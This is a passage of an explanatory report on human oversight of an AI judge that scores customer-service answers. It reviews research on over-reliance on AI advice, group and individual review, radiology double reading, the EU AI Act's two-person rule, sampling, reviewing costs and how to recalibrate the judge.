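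When the three AIs unanimously advised a wrong answer and a participant's first answer was right, the participant abandoned that answer between 58% and 79% of the time, depending on the task. When one of the AIs supported the participant's answer, this happened only 25% to 40% of the time. A single ally had a similar effect in Asch's experiments on conformity.

People also switched to the majority's answer less often when one of five AIs dissented than when all five agreed. The rate fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. But people also switched less often when the majority was correct. On reoffending, that rate fell from 68% to 35%. Dissent therefore reduced over-reliance partly by making people more sceptical in general. When the AIs split three to two, people became less confident, and seeing the advice didn't make them detectably more accurate.

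Following a unanimous group can be sensible, because the AIs in this experiment were more accurate when they agreed, but AI judges often make the same mistakes. The retailer could show the reviewer one combined score and the strongest reason for disagreeing with it, which would take less time to read than five separate explanations.

Reasons can themselves persuade people, even on moral questions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants heard unusual answers from six actors on a video call. Others heard the same answers, with or without a brief justification, from recordings presented as an AI. A control group heard no answers.

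On the researchers' index, where lower numbers mean more conformity, the average was 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The first two didn't differ significantly. The index is hard to interpret because its baseline, according to the paper, came from the control group, who had nobody to conform to.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard an AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, while the human majority mostly got people to agree only aloud. But the actors in the human group gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether AI reasons are more persuasive than human ones. It does suggest that rating privately, which shields reviewers from pressure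 from colleagues, may offer little protection once they have read the AI's justification.

### Rating first or seeing the AI first

A reviewer who rates a case before seeing the AI's score is more likely to disagree with it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

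Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. On findings where the correct answer was clearest, diagnosing first seemed to help when the AI was wrong (66% accuracy against 62%) and to hurt when it was right (94% against 96%), although these differences are small given how few radiologists took part. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image.

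The radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's judgement changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. Committing to a judgement early can therefore also anchor a reviewer, and the retailer shouldn't expect reviewers to correct their mistakes just because they see the AI's score at the end.

A larger trial also found no clear overall advantage to seeing the AI's advice first or second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors diagnose patients from written descriptions with the help of a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who consulted it after answering scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its advice. That three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher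 on final diagnoses and next steps.

Answering first took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. This 9% difference wasn't statistically significant, but it rose to 15% and became significant when the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. If reviewing a customer-service answer normally takes a minute, an extra 9% to 15% would add 1.5 to 2.5 hours per 1,000 answers.

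The comparison wasn't an entirely fair test of answering first, because the AI saw the doctors' answers before giving its own. It had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of the sampled cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The retailer can avoid this by storing the AI judge's score before the reviewer starts and never showing the reviewer's rating to the AI.

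Thinking more independently can take people longer without making them more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI that gave recommendations with one that helped people assess hypotheses. Decisions took 28.9 seconds with recommendations and 48.5 seconds with hypotheses, but overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Recommendations made people more inclined to answer yes than those in the control group, while the hypotheses had no clear effect of that kind. The kinds of mistakes people make can therefore change even when their overall accuracy doesn't.

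Rating first is most useful when the retailer wants to find the AI judge's errors, because it records what the reviewer thought before the AI could influence them. If the retailer only wants to decide on scores quickly, the evidence doesn't justify requiring reviewers to rate every answer first.

### When following the AI is the better choice

If the AI is the better judge, anchoring on it should improve a reviewer's decisions, and resisting it to show independence makes them worse. Fogliato and colleagues' AI was right 94% of the time, so both groups of radiologists would have been more accurate if they had accepted its results. Everett and colleagues' AI scored 87% alone, slightly higher than the doctors who used it, though the difference was not significant.

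But a reviewer needs to know more than an AI's overall accuracy to decide when to follow it. Suppose the retailer's AI judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and is right 95% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time when an agent correctly refuses a refund. A reviewer is right 90% of the time, both overall and on these correct refusals, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

| | All answers | Correct refusals |
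|---|---|---|
| AI judge is right | 95% | 70% |
| Reviewer is right | 90% | 90% |
| They disagree | 14% | 34% |
| Reviewer is right when they disagree | 32% | 79% |

Across all answers, the AI is right in about two-thirds of disagreements, so a reviewer who always overruled it would reduce accuracy from 95% to 90%. But on correct refusals, the reviewer is right in almost four out of five disagreements and should usually overrule the AI. A reviewer who knew only the AI's overall accuracy of 95% would defer to it in both cases and leave its errors on correct refusals uncorrected.

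Reviewers therefore need to know both the AI's error rate and their own on the kind of case in front of them. The same is true of scores. A reviewer who is typically off by 8 points should give the AI's score a weight of 0.88 if the AI is typically off by 3 points, but only 0.39 if it is typically off by 10.

To estimate these error rates, the retailer could have reviewers rate a random sample of each common type of case blind, and have an expert settle the correct answers. With 100 refusals, an estimate of 70% accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish 70% from 95%. The retailer would need to oversample rare types of case, and repeat the exercise whenever it changed the AI judge or its scoring guide.

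## Do groups catch AI errors better than one person?

There is no good evidence yet that a group discussing a case catches more of an AI's errors than one person does. Two experiments have compared groups and individuals who received the same AI advice. Groups accepted more of the AI's mistakes than individuals did in one experiment and fewer in the other.

### Groups that followed the algorithm more

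In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers in the US to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used for this purpose. Ninety-three people decided alone, and another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Each group discussed every case in an anonymous online chat and had to agree on an answer. Everyone did practice cases that showed how often the algorithm was right, then judged six more.

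| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Accepted the algorithm's prediction when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the algorithm's prediction when it was right | 37% | 24% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), but both differences in reliance were statistically significant. The algorithm was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so groups lost most of the accuracy they gained from its correct predictions by also accepting its wrong ones.

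With a better AI, the same behaviour would make groups look much more accurate than individuals. Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 950 are right, and reviewers accept and reject them at the rates in the table. Groups would make 738 correct decisions and individuals 622, but groups would catch only 16 of the 50 wrong verdicts, while individuals would catch about 24. Real reviewers would probably trust such an accurate judge more than these participants trusted COMPAS, but an organisation looking for AI errors should still count the errors caught, not just the correct decisions.

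The chat logs contain some evidence of how groups came to follow the algorithm. Its prediction was always the first message in the chat, and many groups started by discussing it. Some groups also used it as a tiebreaker. In one group that couldn't agree, a participant wrote "let's just go with the machine". A tiebreaker was useful because everyone had to choose the same answer before the group could move on. A calibration panel that can record a split decision would have less need for a tiebreaker.

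Groups did have some advantages. When they correctly overruled the algorithm, they were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones, while the gap for groups was only 1.8 points. A panel might therefore treat people more evenly even if it isn't more accurate overall.

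Group members had little to teach one another about predicting reoffending. In a pilot study, people who didn't see the algorithm's predictions were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The assignment of people to work in groups or alone also wasn't fully random, because 22 people who couldn't be matched with a group were moved to the individual condition.

### Groups that resisted the AI's mistakes

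In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that groups over-relied on AI less than individuals did. They gave 46 master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles in person, with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. The researchers scripted 13 correct answers and six wrong ones, and made the first nine correct to build trust.

All the students first answered each puzzle privately. Twenty-two then saw the AI's answer and decided alone. The others worked in groups of four. Some groups saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it. Others spent a minute agreeing on their own answer, then had another minute to consider the AI's.

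| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.4% |
| Individuals with the AI | 69.1% |
| Groups that discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer | 75.0% |
| Groups that saw the AI's answer before discussing the puzzle | 78.9% |

Neither kind of group was significantly more accurate than the AI alone. The paper reports only six groups, although its statistics imply seven. With so few groups, one or two good puzzle-solvers could have made a large difference to the results.

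The experiment also can't show whether a group should see the AI's answer before the discussion starts. Groups that saw it first had twice as long to discuss it, and they were already more accurate before seeing the AI's advice (57.9% against 50%). Either difference might explain why they finished four points ahead.

For groups that discussed the puzzles before seeing the AI's advice, the researchers could measure the effects of discussion and advice separately. Combining members' private answers, weighted by their confidence, gave 38 errors. Discussion reduced this to 32, and the AI's advice then reduced it to about 19. In these groups, the advice removed about twice as many errors as discussion did, although Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers is the most powerful aid to performance.

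The groups' lower over-reliance is also hard to attribute to discussion. Over-reliance meant giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. An individual's initial answer was private, while a group's was either agreed on by its members or calculated by the researchers from the members' private answers. People may find it harder to abandon an answer that several people support. The retailer could get some of that benefit without discussion by collecting blind ratings and showing them next to the AI's score.

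Neither experiment compared each group's decision with a majority vote of the same number of people who had used the AI separately. Researchers would need that comparison, the one that would matter most to the retailer, to find out what discussion adds.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

The puzzles had answers that a student could demonstrate to the others, so if one member of a group saw why the AI's answer was wrong, the rest could check the reasoning. But nobody can prove in a chat that a particular defendant won't reoffend, so people who disagree have more reason to defer to the algorithm.

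The students also answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, whereas the online workers saw the algorithm's prediction from the start. Answering first may have given the groups independent answers to compare with the AI's. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the students who worked individually also answered first and still relied on the AI more than groups did.

Meeting in person might also have made it easier to object. An experiment with quiz players offers some evidence against this explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams, some playing online and others in person. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, then gave a final answer.

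The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for one of their AIs chosen at random. Teams that had been right at first switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. Online and in-person teams did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they switched. Meeting in person therefore doesn't seem necessary for resisting an AI's mistakes, but nine teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

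The quiz can't show which of the other two explanations is right, because players could check many answers against the clues and also had to answer before seeing the AIs' suggestions. It also didn't include people playing alone with an AI, so it can't show whether teams did better than individuals would have.

| | Reoffending | Logic puzzles | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could members demonstrate the right answer? | No | Yes | Often |
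| What did people do before seeing the AI's answer? | Nothing | Answered privately, and some groups then agreed on an answer | Agreed on a team answer |
| Where did they meet? | Online | In person | Both |
| Over-reliance in groups compared with individuals | Higher | Lower | Not tested |

The reoffending and puzzle experiments differ in all three respects, and also in their participants and the AI's accuracy. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give the same kind of group questions with and without demonstrable answers, and randomly decide whether members answered alone first.

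Until someone does that, the retailer has more reason to expect discussion to help with refund rules than with courtesy, where a divided group could easily settle on the AI's score.

The quiz also showed a risk of using several AI judges. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A facilitator who shows a panel two AI scores should therefore not present their agreement as confirmation that the score is correct.

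An AI can be useful early in a meeting if it contributes facts instead of a verdict. In *It Depends on the Timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) gave members of online teams different pieces of information for a product-development decision. Teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of the discussion rather than the second. Yan and Gurkan suggest that the early contribution encouraged members to share what they knew. In a calibration meeting, software could show the customer's order history at the start but hold back the AI judge's score until everyone has rated the answer.

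### Adding a second human opinion

A second reviewer could help without a meeting by giving an opinion for the first reviewer to see alongside the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). In the first, 428 online workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They all saw an AI's verdict, which was right on 15 of the reviews, and some also saw another worker's. The researchers chose these second opinions from workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

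Second opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most often reduced over-reliance by 12 percentage points but increased under-reliance by six. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the harm was slightly larger:

change in accuracy = (0.25 × 12) − (0.75 × 6) = −1.5 percentage points

The change is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. But if the purpose is to find the AI's errors, reducing over-reliance could be worth some extra false alarms.

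The second opinions were often wrong. The agreement rates imply that the three sets of workers were right on about 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews. A trained reviewer might have been more helpful. The workers also gave no reasons, so participants could see that someone disagreed with the AI but had no argument to evaluate. Disagreement made participants less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

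The second experiment, with 516 new participants, presented the same opinions as coming from either a person or another AI. The label made no significant difference to how much people relied on the first AI. In two of the four versions with a second opinion, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's verdict.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion, but most of them never did. Among the 31 who asked at least once and received opinions that usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. Their under-reliance didn't rise significantly. But these 31 people had chosen to ask for help, and their accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%).

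They also weren't very good at knowing when they needed help. They asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. The retailer shouldn't count on reviewers to send the right cases to a colleague. It could also have a second person check a random sample.

A second person can also judge the case without seeing the AI's verdict, as in the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated for settling disagreements between a person and an AI. Their results for those disagreements help explain why it was more accurate overall than showing one person the AI's advice, but less accurate when the AI was wrong:

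| When a person and the AI disagreed | One person who then saw the AI's advice | Blind second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

When the first person had correctly objected to the AI's answer, the second person overruled the objection more than half the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The second person might have agreed more often if the first could have explained the objection, as they could in a calibration meeting. The simulation couldn't test this because it used existing individual decisions.

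The procedure's accuracy depends heavily on who the second person is. When the first person was among the least accurate third, a second person from the most accurate third made the procedure 17 percentage points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice, while a second person from the least accurate third made it about one point less accurate. An organisation with one expert should therefore use that expert on disputed cases.

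The same procedure can also save reviewers' time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compared it with a human-only majority vote on six datasets, including ones on medical diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting. The procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

### What double reading in radiology shows

Radiologists have long checked cases in pairs. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a discussion settles cases that either finds suspicious. Researchers have tested adding AI to pooled human readings and using it to replace one of the readers.

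Natali and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Federico Cabitza and others on double reading. Groups of readers who were initially less accurate than an AI significantly outperformed it under majority voting. This is evidence for pooling judgements, which doesn't require a meeting.

The large screening studies ask whether AI can do the work of a second radiologist. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI all assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. The researchers could then compare different combinations of readers for the same women:

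| Readers | Cancers detected |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI didn't reduce the number of cancers found. Keeping the second radiologist would have found eight more, but would have taken about 7,000 extra readings per additional cancer. That much extra work may be worthwhile for cancer but not for a customer-service score.

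MASAI, another Swedish study, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read those with the highest AI risk score. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They also found more cancers with AI in PRAIM, a German study of about 463,000 women, but that study was not randomised because radiologists could choose when to use the AI.

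These studies measure how many cancers the whole system finds, so they don't show that one person can catch an AI's mistakes as well as two can. If an AI points out enough cancers that radiologists would have missed, the system can improve even if the radiologists never correct the AI. In PRAIM, for example, the software warned radiologists when they had marked a mammogram as normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. These warnings, in which the AI checked the radiologists instead of being overseen by them, led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

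The discussions in ScreenTrustCAD come closer to a panel reviewing an AI judge. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. A later analysis found that they recalled about 5% of women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with about 14% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged had cancer, compared with about 3% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged.

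The radiologists may have been too sceptical of the AI. But they may also have recalled only the most convincing cases it flagged, which would raise the proportion of recalled women with cancer even if the radiologists were right to dismiss the rest. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what happened to the women who weren't recalled. A retailer would likewise need to check some of the AI judge's flags that its panel dismissed.

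Screening programmes can find errors that every reader missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. In MASAI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The retailer's nearest equivalent is a customer who writes in again after the AI judge and its reviewers have all accepted an answer.

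### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their face or another physical feature with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

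The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. It also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the two-person requirement as disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the obligations for this category of system until 2 December 2027.

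Requiring both people to confirm a match means that either of them can block it. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%:

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

The second person still helps, but much less. Their errors are likely to be correlated because both people see the same two photographs and know that the software has declared a match. The Act requires separate verification, but it doesn't require either person to judge the photographs before learning the software's conclusion. An organisation could strengthen the check by mixing in pairs that the software hadn't matched, so that staff couldn't assume every pair was a likely match.

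The two-person rule also blocks more true matches than one person would. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, independently of the other, together they will block nearly 10%. That may be acceptable when a false match could lead to someone's arrest.

The law doesn't require the two people to discuss the match or reach a consensus, so it supports separate checks more than calibration meetings. It also wouldn't require two people to check the retailer's AI judge. Software that evaluates workers' performance can count as high-risk under another part of the Act, which triggers a general duty of human oversight but not the two-person rule.

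### Errors that no reviewer can recognise

Suppose an agent wrongly tells a customer who is moving abroad that their kettle will work on the mains voltage there. The AI judge gives the answer full marks, and three reviewers accept the score because none of them knows about voltages. Checking the manufacturer's manual or asking one electrician would help more than adding three more reviewers who don't know either.

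People often miss the same things. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined how often three human readers were all wrong about the same item. In one set of judgements, this happened 39 times as often as it would have if their errors had been independent. In two other sets, it happened 2.7 times as often. For example, if each reader is wrong 10% of the time, three independent readers would all be wrong on one item in 1,000. At 2.7 times that rate, they would all be wrong on about three items in 1,000, and at 39 times, on 39.

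More accurate readers had fewer of these shared failures, but the drop was smaller than it would be if readers' errors were independent. If three readers err independently and each halves their error rate, the chance that all three are wrong falls by seven-eighths. In these data, that chance fell roughly in proportion to the individual error rate, so halving the error rate would only halve it. The members of a panel may therefore all be wrong together more often than their individual test scores suggest.

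The same research covered 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams whose members could see one another's forecasts. Three people from the same team were all wrong 1.21 times as often as three people from different teams. Forecasters who had received the same training, but weren't necessarily teammates, shared no more errors than those with different training. Seeing one another's forecasts may have led teammates to make the same errors, which is another reason to record ratings before a panel talks. But people may not have joined teams at random, so the cause could be something else.

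AI systems now do work that even an expert would find hard to check completely. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under the lead agent. Catching these errors often required scientific judgement or looking at the results, particularly graphs that one of the agents had drawn.

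In the second experiment, 42% of all corrections were of errors that a subordinate agent had caught in someone else's work. The lead agent's catches of others' errors made up 25%, and the scientist's 8%. These percentages don't mean that the scientist couldn't have recognised the other errors, because an agent may have corrected them first. Errors that nobody noticed aren't among the corrections, so the record may make the team look more reliable than it was. We also can't tell from one person supervising agents whether a panel would have found more errors.

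Reviewers can sometimes find an error without knowing the answer beforehand. In the quiz experiment, teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases even though neither they nor their AIs had given it at first. The AIs' explanations may have supplied a missing clue, or the players may have had more time to think.

Questioning the AI might help too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people who talked with a language model were more accurate than people or the model alone. Bowman's team hypothesized that contradictions would be easier to notice when a model was defending a wrong answer, but a model that is consistently wrong would not contradict itself.

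The practical remedy is for the retailer to let reviewers answer "I can't tell" and send those cases to someone with the relevant knowledge. This would catch the voltage error only if at least one reviewer realised that voltage mattered. To find errors that nobody suspects, the retailer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as product manuals, returned goods and repeat complaints.

### The experiment nobody has run

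No published study appears to have tested a full calibration meeting on an AI judge in everyday use. In the group experiments, people saw an AI's answer to a prediction, a puzzle or a quiz question, while the screening studies measured how well radiologists and AI performed together. None tested whether a panel that rates an AI judge's work blind, discusses the differences and adjusts the scores does better than the same reviewers working separately.

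The retailer could run such a test itself. It could mix 400 answers that an expert had found its AI judge scored wrongly with a larger number that it scored correctly. Panels of three would rate all the answers blind. For a random half of the answers, the retailer would use the median of the blind ratings. For the rest, the panel would then meet and agree on a score. If the median caught 70% of the wrong scores and the meetings caught 80%, 200 wrong scores in each half would be barely enough to detect the difference. The retailer would need several panels, because with only one, a single persuasive reviewer could determine the result.

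A fair comparison should also count reviewers' time. If a meeting takes as much reviewer time as having two more people rate each answer blind, the retailer should compare three-person panels that meet against five-person panels that don't. The retailer should also count how many correct scores each method makes wrong, since a panel that raised every score would correct many of a strict judge's errors by accident.

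## How could a few panels oversee millions of AI judgements?

A panel can review a few hundred answers in a week, while an AI judge can score a million in a day. The panel's work is therefore valuable mainly for what it reveals about the answers nobody reviewed, and for how it changes the AI judge's future scores. Suppose the retailer grows until its AI judge scores a million answers a day. (Its figures are still invented illustrations.)

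### What a random sample reveals

The retailer draws 400 of the day's answers at random, and its reviewers find that the AI judge scored 20 of them wrongly. The estimated error rate is 5%, and its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021

The true rate is therefore probably between 3% and 7%, or 30,000 to 70,000 wrong scores a day. A sample of 400 is almost as precise for a million answers as for 20,000, so sampling can keep up with a very busy AI judge. Halving the margin of error would take a sample of 1,600.

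Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose that once in 10,000 answers, the AI judge gives full marks to an agent who has revealed another customer's address. That happens 100 times a day, but the probability that a sample of 400 includes even one case is only 4%:

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ = 0.04

The retailer needs to sample about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. At 400 a day, that takes 75 days, during which the AI judge makes about 7,500 of them. If reviewers notice 70% of the errors they see, the retailer needs about 43,000 answers to have the same chance of catching one. Random sampling is therefore a poor defence against rare, serious errors, and the retailer would do better to search all the answers for addresses.

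Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate too. Suppose a majority of three reviewers catches 78% of wrong verdicts and mistakenly flags 3% of right ones. If 1% of the AI's verdicts are wrong, the panel will flag nearly 4% of verdicts, and most of those flags will be false alarms. An expert should check the flagged cases before the retailer reports an error rate.

### Choosing which answers to review

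In a random sample with a 5% error rate, reviewers spend 95% of their time on scores that were already right. They would find more errors if the retailer picked risky cases, such as refusals, complaints and scores close to 60. But the error rate among risky cases isn't the error rate of the whole stream, as this example shows:

| | Answers a day | Reviewed | Wrong scores found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
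| Refusals and complaints | 100,000 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% |

Reviewers found 34 errors in 400 answers, or 8.5%. To estimate the overall rate, the retailer has to weight each group by its share of the stream:

(0.1 × 15%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 3.3%

The low-risk group produces 18,000 wrong scores a day and the high-risk group 15,000. If the retailer had reviewed only high-risk answers, it would have missed the source of more than half its wrong scores.

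Reviewers' time is most useful where the AI's scores are a poor guide to human ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) works out how to divide human ratings between groups of cases. In one example with two groups of 500, the most efficient plan used 33 ratings in the group where the AI predicted human ratings well and 61 in the group where it predicted them badly. A plan that put most of the ratings in the wrong group needed 195 for the same precision. But in many of Kim's examples, sampling both groups at the same rate was nearly as efficient as the best division. The best division saved barely 2% of ratings when the AI was moderately better in one group, and up to 12.9% when it was much better.

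The retailer could instead run several AI judges and send reviewers the answers on which the judges disagree. In one test, Kohli's nine AI judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions. Their majority verdict was wrong on 37% of those questions and 9% of the rest. Reviewing only the disputed questions would have cut the work by about a third and included about 90% of the majority's errors, but it would have missed the 29 errors where the judges all agreed.

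*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by AI scores, and adding more elaborate methods only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost. The retailer could have people check 200 answers drawn at random from the whole stream and 200 that look risky or disputed. It could estimate the error rate from the random half alone and use the other half to look for faults.

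### What the reviewing costs

Suppose five reviewers rate all 400 answers blind, at three minutes per rating. That takes 100 hours of work (5 × 400 × 3 minutes). They then meet to discuss the 60 most disputed answers for ten minutes each, which takes another 50 hours (5 × 60 × 10 minutes). The total is 150 hours, or 30 hours per reviewer, so one panel could do this about once a week. Giving five blind ratings to each of the million answers produced in a day would take 250,000 hours.

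The best use of 150 hours depends on the purpose. If the retailer only wants to know the AI judge's error rate, it could assign one reviewer to each of 3,000 answers. That would reduce the margin of error from 2.1 percentage points to 0.8, although a single reviewer raises more false alarms than a panel. If it wants to settle individual scores fairly or write a new rule, it needs several opinions on the same answer.

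It could also start with two blind ratings per answer and add three more only where the first two differ widely. If that happened for a third of the answers, the blind ratings would take 60 hours instead of 100. But if the first two reviewers made the same mistake, the answer wouldn't get the extra ratings that might reveal it.

Three minutes may be far too short for complicated cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that people assessing conversations with automated phone agents took roughly 24 to 36 minutes per case. These assessors compared the spoken conversation with a text version and an ideal one, and traced how the agent recovered from each misheard word. At 30 minutes per rating, the retailer's blind ratings alone would take 1,000 hours.

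Each of the 60 answers takes 50 minutes of reviewers' time, which is a lot if the discussion only decides those 60 scores. But if 5% of answers are correct refusals, a discussion that leads to a better rule for refusals could affect 50,000 scores a day.

### Turning a panel's decisions into better scores

The panel that raised the kettle answer from 52 to 75 can also affect how the AI judge scores answers the panel will never see. It can add a rule to the scoring guide, such as that a correct refusal with a reasonable alternative counts as solving the problem. It can add the kettle answer to the AI judge's instructions as a worked example, with the score and the reason. If the AI judge is too strict in general, the retailer can rescale all the judge's scores. With enough human-scored answers, the retailer can also train the judge further, which changes the model itself instead of its instructions.

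*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* applies the worked-example approach on a small scale. After rating blind, its two raters took cases where they both disagreed with the AI and added them to the scoring guide as new examples, up to two for each described level of the scale. The AI judge scored 4,210 remarks that surgeons had made to trainees during operations, so a few hours of human work influenced a much larger set of judgements.

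The raters and the AI judge then scored 30 remarks that hadn't been used in the calibration. Agreement between the AI and the raters' average, measured by a kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily, ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for how actionable the remark was. The two raters' agreement with each other ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. But the study doesn't compare the AI's scores before and after the new examples, so we can't tell how much of this agreement is due to the examples. The estimates are also imprecise because they're based on only 30 remarks. The 95% interval for timeliness is 0.32 to 0.76.

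*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured the effect of changing an AI judge's instructions. The AI judges scored four responses to each of 1,753 requests, and had to give the best response the highest score. With a large OpenAI model, accuracy was 71.7%. Adding one sentence to the instructions about what mattered in that type of task raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, with the clearest gains in mathematics. Adding a scored example raised it by 1 to 2 points. When the researchers averaged eight scores from the same model, the sentence still helped but the example no longer did.

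These examples came from the same general type of task and didn't address a known mistake. An example that a panel chose because the AI judge had misread a rule might help more. Lail and Markham also work for a company that sells AI evaluation, though they recommend a cheap technique that anyone can use.

Rewriting a guide doesn't always help. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes six versions of an AI judge that rated the quality of 54 collections of computer code. The first version matched the reference score exactly 46.3% of the time. Four rounds of tighter definitions and new rules left that figure between 42.6% and 46.3%. Asking the judge to write its reasons before its score, with no change to the criteria, raised it to 51.9%. These differences are small, as the rise to 51.9% represents only three more collections than the first version matched. A model calibrated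 to human scores produced most of the reference scores, so the test partly measured agreement with another AI.

In Wahi's results, the final version of the judge matched the reference score 80% of the time on the 15 collections used to adjust it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set. A panel that checks a new rule on the cases that inspired it will likewise overestimate how well the rule works.

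The retailer should therefore test each change on fresh answers, including kinds of answer that the change wasn't supposed to affect. Suppose it tries the new refusal rule on 200 refusals and 200 other answers:

| | Right before | Right after | Answers a day | Change in right scores a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 140 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 50,000 | +10,000 |
| Other answers | 194 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 950,000 | −19,000 |

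The rule works well on refusals but might do more harm than good overall, perhaps because the AI judge has started to excuse agents who refuse valid requests. A loss of four answers in 200 could also be due to chance, so the retailer should test more of the other answers before deciding.

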